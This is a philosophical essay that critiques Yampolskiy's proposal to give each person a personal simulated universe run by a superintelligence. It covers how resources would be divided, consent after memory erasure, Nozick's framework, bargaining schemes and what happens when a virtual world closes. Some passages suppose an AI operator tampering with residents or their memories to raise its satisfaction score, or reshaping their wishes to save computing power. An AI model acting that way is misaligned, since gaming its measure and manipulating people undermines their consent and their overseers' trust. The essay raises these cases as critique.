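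In her own simulated world, a widow could be a king, a slave or a villain, and the world would not have to be fair or free of pain. Her partner could be alive there and come home from work this evening.

With separate simulated worlds, nobody would have to vote or give way, even on small details. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Yampolskiy gave the example of two religions that claim the same holy site. They cannot divide it, but each could have a copy. Simulated life could also have an "undo button" for actions that people regret.

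Even if people don't have to agree with one another, the system has to know exactly what each person means. Early versions might need precise instructions, and Yampolskiy cites a wish for immortality that an online project drafted in 2006. In about 200 words, it covers details such as how fast the body heals, how many days a year it may be ill, and what the person must say five times in order to die. Yampolskiy considers even this wording far from foolproof.

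### Who runs the base layer

Simulated universes run on a base layer of physical machines, which need energy, repairs and protection. Yampolskiy expects a superintelligence to act as the "operating system" for this layer and to divide resources among the universes. He lists this as an area of concern and leaves the security of the machines to future work.

Dividing resources brings back the need for compromise. For example, the base layer might have 100 units of computing power for two residents, a hermit who needs 10 units for his ideal world and an emperor who needs 190 for hers. A resident who gets fewer units than they need gets a proportional share of their ideal world.

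| Rule | Units for hermit | Units for emperor | Hermit's share of ideal | Emperor's share of ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 100% | 26% |
| Equal satisfaction | 5 | 95 | 50% | 50% |
| Highest total satisfaction | 10 | 90 | 100% | 47% |

Dividing resources equally leaves the hermit with 40 units he has no use for. Equalizing satisfaction rewards people for having wishes that take more resources to fulfill. Reasonable people could defend any of the three rules, but the hermit and the emperor cannot both have the rule they prefer.

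Abundant energy might postpone the need to ration simulated worlds. Yampolskiy cites Bostrom's estimate that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of simulated universes. But Yampolskiy also suggests that people who live as software could have copies of themselves, each in its own simulation. If one person and all her copies each made one copy a year, there would be more than a trillion of them after 40 years, so somebody would have to limit copying.

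Two of the rules in the table also require a measure of satisfaction, and Yampolskiy admits that such measures are "notoriously hard to design and easy to abuse". He suggests asking residents how satisfied they are while they are inside, asking again as they watch a recording of themselves from outside, and letting them try other people's simulations, perhaps all of them. Spending one day in each of 8 billion universes would take about 22 million years. Also, as Sobel argued, living one life changes how a person experiences the next. Yampolskiy simply assumes that the AI will not tamper with residents to improve its score. This assumption matters a lot because the AI would control everything a resident perceives, and perhaps her memories too.

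He also argues that a failure of the AI would harm only a simulated universe and its virtual inhabitants. That may be true of a fault in one universe, but a fault in what he calls the "substrate", the underlying machinery, could reach everyone. In the interview he said that aligning the substrate was the only thing left to solve, yet he also compared controlling a superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. His proposal therefore depends on solving a problem he considers impossible, even though it avoids another that he considers probably impossible.

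Dan Faggella, founder of the AI research company Emerj, described a similar arrangement in a 2013 essay that Yampolskiy quotes. Because one person's freedom soon interferes with another's in the physical world, Faggella imagined a "Singleton", Bostrom's term for a single agency that makes the highest-level decisions, ruling the physical world beneath "a great sea of individual consciousnesses". The singleton would keep the machines safe and eliminate competition in the physical world. People could do as they liked in their own virtual worlds, including changing the laws of physics, but they could not replace the singleton.

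Faggella's later essays pay more attention to this danger. Emerj's *Substrate Monopoly* argues that whoever controls the computers that house people's lives "effectively controls human destiny". It predicts that hardware companies, AI developers, consumer technology firms and governments will compete for that control. In a 2022 Emerj essay on personal universes, Faggella asks how governments could stop the owners of the hardware and software from exploiting the people inside, but leaves the question open. Companies that set defaults today have less power than such an owner would, because their users still have bodies, homes and neighbours that do not depend on the service.

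### Consent after forgetting

Residents could enter a personal universe while robots cared for their bodies, or as software copies of their minds. In both cases, Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be desirable for them to "forget" that they are in a simulation, to prevent solipsism syndrome, a feeling that nothing outside one's own mind is real.

A widow might agree to enter a simulated world where her partner is still alive, and to forget that her partner died. She knows what she is giving up when she enters, so her consent at that point may be valid. Five years later, the system makes her partner more agreeable, or lets her old friends drift away because they unsettle her. She cannot refuse either change, because she doesn't know the system is making it. Her original consent would cover these changes only if she had foreseen them or knowingly given the system unlimited authority over her.

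Leaving would be just as difficult, because a person who has forgotten she is in a simulation cannot ask to leave it. If she says she wants to get away from everything, the system could reasonably take this as a request for a holiday and simulate one. The 2006 wish for immortality, by contrast, assumes that the person who made it remembers the words that would end it.

A scheduled return would help, but the widow would need months outside before her decision about going back meant much. In Nozick's 1974 version of the experience machine, customers come out of the tank after two years, for ten minutes or ten hours, to choose their next two years. On that schedule, she would learn about her partner's death all over again and then have a few hours to decide. Alternatively, she could authorise her sister to wake her under agreed conditions, but her sister would then have to judge how well the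 widow was living.

It would be simpler to let people remember that their world is simulated, as they would in the kind of simulation Rodley defends. Solipsism syndrome might trouble some of them, but that is a weak reason to remove everyone's ability to object. The widow would benefit more from forgetting, because she could not fully enjoy her partner's return while remembering that a machine was generating him. That benefit would also give the system a strong reason to recommend forgetting.

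### Nozick's framework for utopia

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick also offers a very different way to let people live by their own ideas of happiness. He argues that people differ too much for any single community to be best for all of them, so he proposes a framework in which people can form any community they like, persuade others to join, and leave when they want. A community may have strict rules that a state could not justly impose on everyone, because its members have chosen them.

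He develops this idea through another thought experiment. You can imagine any world and live in it, with any inhabitants you like. But the inhabitants have the same power, so they can leave for worlds they imagine. If you make yourself king, your subjects will go unless you offer them something better than they could get elsewhere, so only worlds that nobody wants to leave will last.

Personal universes remove this check, because the king's subjects are characters that the system generates, and they stay no matter how he treats them. What a person can have depends on the AI and the universe's share of the computing power, not on what other people will freely accept, as it does in Nozick's framework.

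Nozick recognised that real communities are not as easy to leave as imaginary ones. Moving costs money, and so does finding out about other places. Some communities might keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, and children need special protection because they did not choose where they live. He gave a central authority the job of settling disputes between communities and protecting the right to leave. Being able to leave therefore requires at least four things, and the table shows whether two kinds of resident have them.

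| What exit requires | Resident who remembers | Resident who has forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of alternatives | Yes, if the system describes other worlds honestly | No |
| Means to leave | Only if the base layer carries out her request | No, because she cannot make the request |
| Somewhere to go | Other simulations, and the physical world if she still has a body and it is habitable | The same places, if someone wakes her |
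| Protection of children | Depends on outside rules | Depends on outside rules, and she cannot tell her children the truth |

A dissatisfied resident could move to another simulation but would still be subject to the same base layer. Nozick's framework has a milder form of this problem, since people cannot easily leave the authority that protects their right to leave. If that authority collapsed, though, they would still have their farms, tools and friends, whereas residents of a personal universe would depend on the operator for their entire simulated environment.

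Children are especially difficult for Yampolskiy's proposal, and he does not discuss them. A newborn has hardly any values for an AI to learn. If the system gave her a universe at birth, it would help create the preferences it then satisfied. If she grew up in her mother's universe instead, she would live in a world an AI had optimised for someone else. Nozick wanted children to learn about the range of communities open to them. Under Yampolskiy's proposal, that would mean regular contact with real people outside their universe, even if their parents objected.

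### Friends with wills of their own

The objection about children also applies to anyone a resident needs as a real companion. In a 2022 essay, Faggella predicts simulated partners with "no needs of their own", who would care only about the user. Many people would enjoy that, at least for a while, but a real sister sometimes wants something different and may be right. The widow's sister told her to cry, which a companion designed only to soothe her would not have done.

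A system could also simulate disagreement, but if the simulated sister has no experiences, the widow is alone, however lively the conversation. If the sister does have experiences, she is another person with interests of her own, and it is wrong to create her solely to suit the widow. Yampolskiy's characters are supposed to have no consciousness, but nobody has a reliable test to confirm this.

Yampolskiy would also let real people visit each other, or share a universe if they can find values they all accept. He concedes that a shared universe would fit each of them less well, and wants a "divorce" option. This seems reasonable, but people would have to compromise again whenever they wanted to do something together. It also does nothing for the widow's real sister if the widow prefers the simulated one.

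People also care about the lives of others they never meet. Yampolskiy claims that his solution is better for everyone except agents who want the world to fit other agents' values less well. This exception describes spiteful agents, but it has to cover far more people. A missionary wants others to know the truth, an abolitionist wants slavery to end everywhere, and a conservationist wants a real forest to survive. A simulation of success gives none of them what they want. Copying the holy site has the same weakness, since believers may value the original for what happened there.

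A resident's wishes could also be cruel. Yampolskiy says that people could be malevolent in their own universes and hopes that what happens there stays there. But in the 2024 interview he said he would not want a game in which children are literally tortured, because it seems unethical by human standards. If the children can suffer, he is right, and such games have to be banned in every universe. To enforce the ban, someone must inspect private worlds and decide which characters count as victims.

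### Bargaining over private utopias

In a 2021 online debate about these limits, one AI safety researcher defended private utopias as a minimum standard for a good outcome, since a future in which everyone gets a world as isolated as they wish would be much better than extinction. Another replied that people spend much of their lives competing for status, so residents might simulate enemies to punish or inferiors to rule over. The first researcher would forbid anyone to simulate existing people without their consent but would allow invented inferiors, while admitting that this could be bad.

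The critic asked why even that ban would survive. Suppose millions of people want to punish a simulation of the same notorious man, and only he and a few others object. The defender suggested a bargain among everyone alive when the AI starts, with everyone's death as the outcome if they fail to agree. Before bargaining, the AI would correct each person's scores so that they ignored how other people live:

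corrected score of (*x*, *y*, *z*) = the highest value of *u*(*x*, *y′*, *z*) for any *y′*

Here *u* is the person's real score, *x* is their own experience, *y* is everyone else's, and *z* covers facts that nobody experiences directly. The AI replaces *y* with whatever *y′* the person would like best. Suppose a devout man gives his ideal life a score of 9 if everyone else keeps his religion's rules and 3 if they don't. His corrected score is 9 in both cases, so his disapproval gives him no bargaining power.

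In a second round, people bargain with their real scores and keep the first result if they cannot improve on it. This lets them trade. Suppose Anna's and Ben's worlds each contain something that adds 1 point to its owner's score and takes 3 from the other person's. If both give these things up, each loses 1 point and gains 3. If Ben's were worth 5 points to him, the trade would leave him worse off, and he could refuse it.

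This method protects minorities from a disapproving majority better than a vote would. But it treats kindness the same way it treats bigotry. If a mother cannot bear her son's decision to live as a slave, the first round would remove her concern too, and in the second she would have to offer him something to change his mind. Someone who thinks people are responsible for one another would not accept that as a neutral starting point.

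Participants in the debate also raised practical difficulties. People could lie about their scores to get a better deal. An AI lawyer could represent each person, but it would have the same reason to exaggerate as its client, and the bargain could fail if enough lawyers exaggerated. People born later would have no part in the bargaining and would depend on what the original parties wanted for them. With separate universes, people would have fewer things to agree on, but they would still have to agree on, among other things, who counts as a person and what anyone may do to a person.

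### The freedom to be off

Giving people many worlds to choose from may still fall short of pluralism. *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered* (Frischmann and Selinger, 2020) argues that people can justify different views of the good life and need surroundings that let them pursue those views. This requires "freedom to be off", the ability to live without a system always shaping what one does. It also requires freedom from "engineered determinism", in which designers decide in advance what people will do and want.

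Frischmann and Selinger make the argument with a version of Nozick's experience machine that nobody chooses to enter. In their version, large companies gradually connect sensors and automated systems until these cover the Earth, leaving nowhere outside, and give everybody the most happiness at the lowest social cost. They say that building this world would amount to forcing everyone into Nozick's machine. When they put the case to the philosopher Peter Singer, he replied that optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be worth more than democracy.

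Singer's reply is consistent for a hedonist, but it assumes that the system would make people very happy, not just satisfy them with as little as possible. Frischmann and Selinger point out that the least expensive way to please billions of people may be to lower their expectations. A personal universe avoids part of this objection because it is meant to serve a person's values, which could include hardship. But its base layer would have a similar incentive if computing power were scarce. Satisfying the emperor takes 190 units, but only 10 would be needed if the system turned her into a hermit. If she had also forgotten that the system existed, she would have no reason to suspect it.

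The demand for an off switch is the stronger half of the argument. People can accept it whether they think virtual life is shallow or wonderful, and it rules out compulsory entry and permanent forgetting. It also gives people a reason to keep their bodies, because a person who exists only as software could not switch the system off and return to physical life.

The objection to engineered determinism applies less clearly. Rodley reports Chalmers's reply that virtual worlds are usually open-ended and users make real choices in them. The reply works for a world with stable rules, but a personal universe keeps adjusting to its resident. If the widow quarrels with her partner and apologizes, but the system alters him so that they make up, her apology has changed nothing. The system could leave the quarrel alone if she valued real consequences, but it would need a way to determine when to stop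 intervening.

Frischmann and Selinger also doubt that popular support could justify building a simulated world with no physical world outside it. People's preferences come partly from the technology they grew up with, and later generations would have no chance to form different ones. Their argument is compatible with adults entering simulations, but it supports keeping a physical world they can return to, with enough inhabitants and working institutions to make returning worthwhile.

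### When a virtual world closes

An off switch for a simulated world protects its residents only if they control it. *The real ethical problem with metaverses* (2023), by philosophers at the University of Waikato, argues that relationships and projects in an advanced virtual world can be as valuable as those in the physical world. If so, an operator who closes such a world can seriously harm its residents. The danger is greatest when changes to the world persist, most people use it, they can do almost everything there, and one private company owns it. Residents could then lose their work, social life and identity all at once, with no competing world to move to.

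If a simulated world shut down, its user might also lose friends who exist nowhere else. *The real ethical problem with metaverses* describes a hypothetical person who searches for a best friend after a shutdown and discovers that the friend was an AI that existed only in that world. Personal universes would make such losses much more common, because nearly everyone in them could be a generated character.

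Even a short interruption would be worse in a virtual community than a similar failure in a town. Rodley observes that neighbours in a town can still meet and trade during a blackout, but residents of a virtual community lose the community when they lose power or the servers fail. He therefore treats ownership of the equipment as basic to welfare. Giving residents their own government would not be enough. According to a critical account he cites, the user-led government of the virtual world Decentraland had "no actual authority".

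The Waikato philosophers suggest treating a dominant virtual world as a public utility. Governments could guarantee that it stays available without prescribing how companies build it, much as they can require electricity for every home without choosing the power stations. Other rules could require fair notice before a closure, compensation, and help moving people's digital lives to another system. Full state ownership would protect residents from a company's profit motive, but it would be expensive and make censorship easier. The philosophers prefer a joint arrangement between industry, civil society and governments.

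These remedies suit a shared virtual world better than a personal universe. Fair notice is useless to someone who has forgotten that she lives in a simulation, unless the operator restores her memory first. Compensation would not replace the widow's simulated partner, who depends on the operator's software and on years of stored conversations. The proposal to make an operator's software public when the operator shuts a world down would help her most. If she had her own copy of the stored data, another provider with the necessary machines could then keep her world running, provided she could pay for them.
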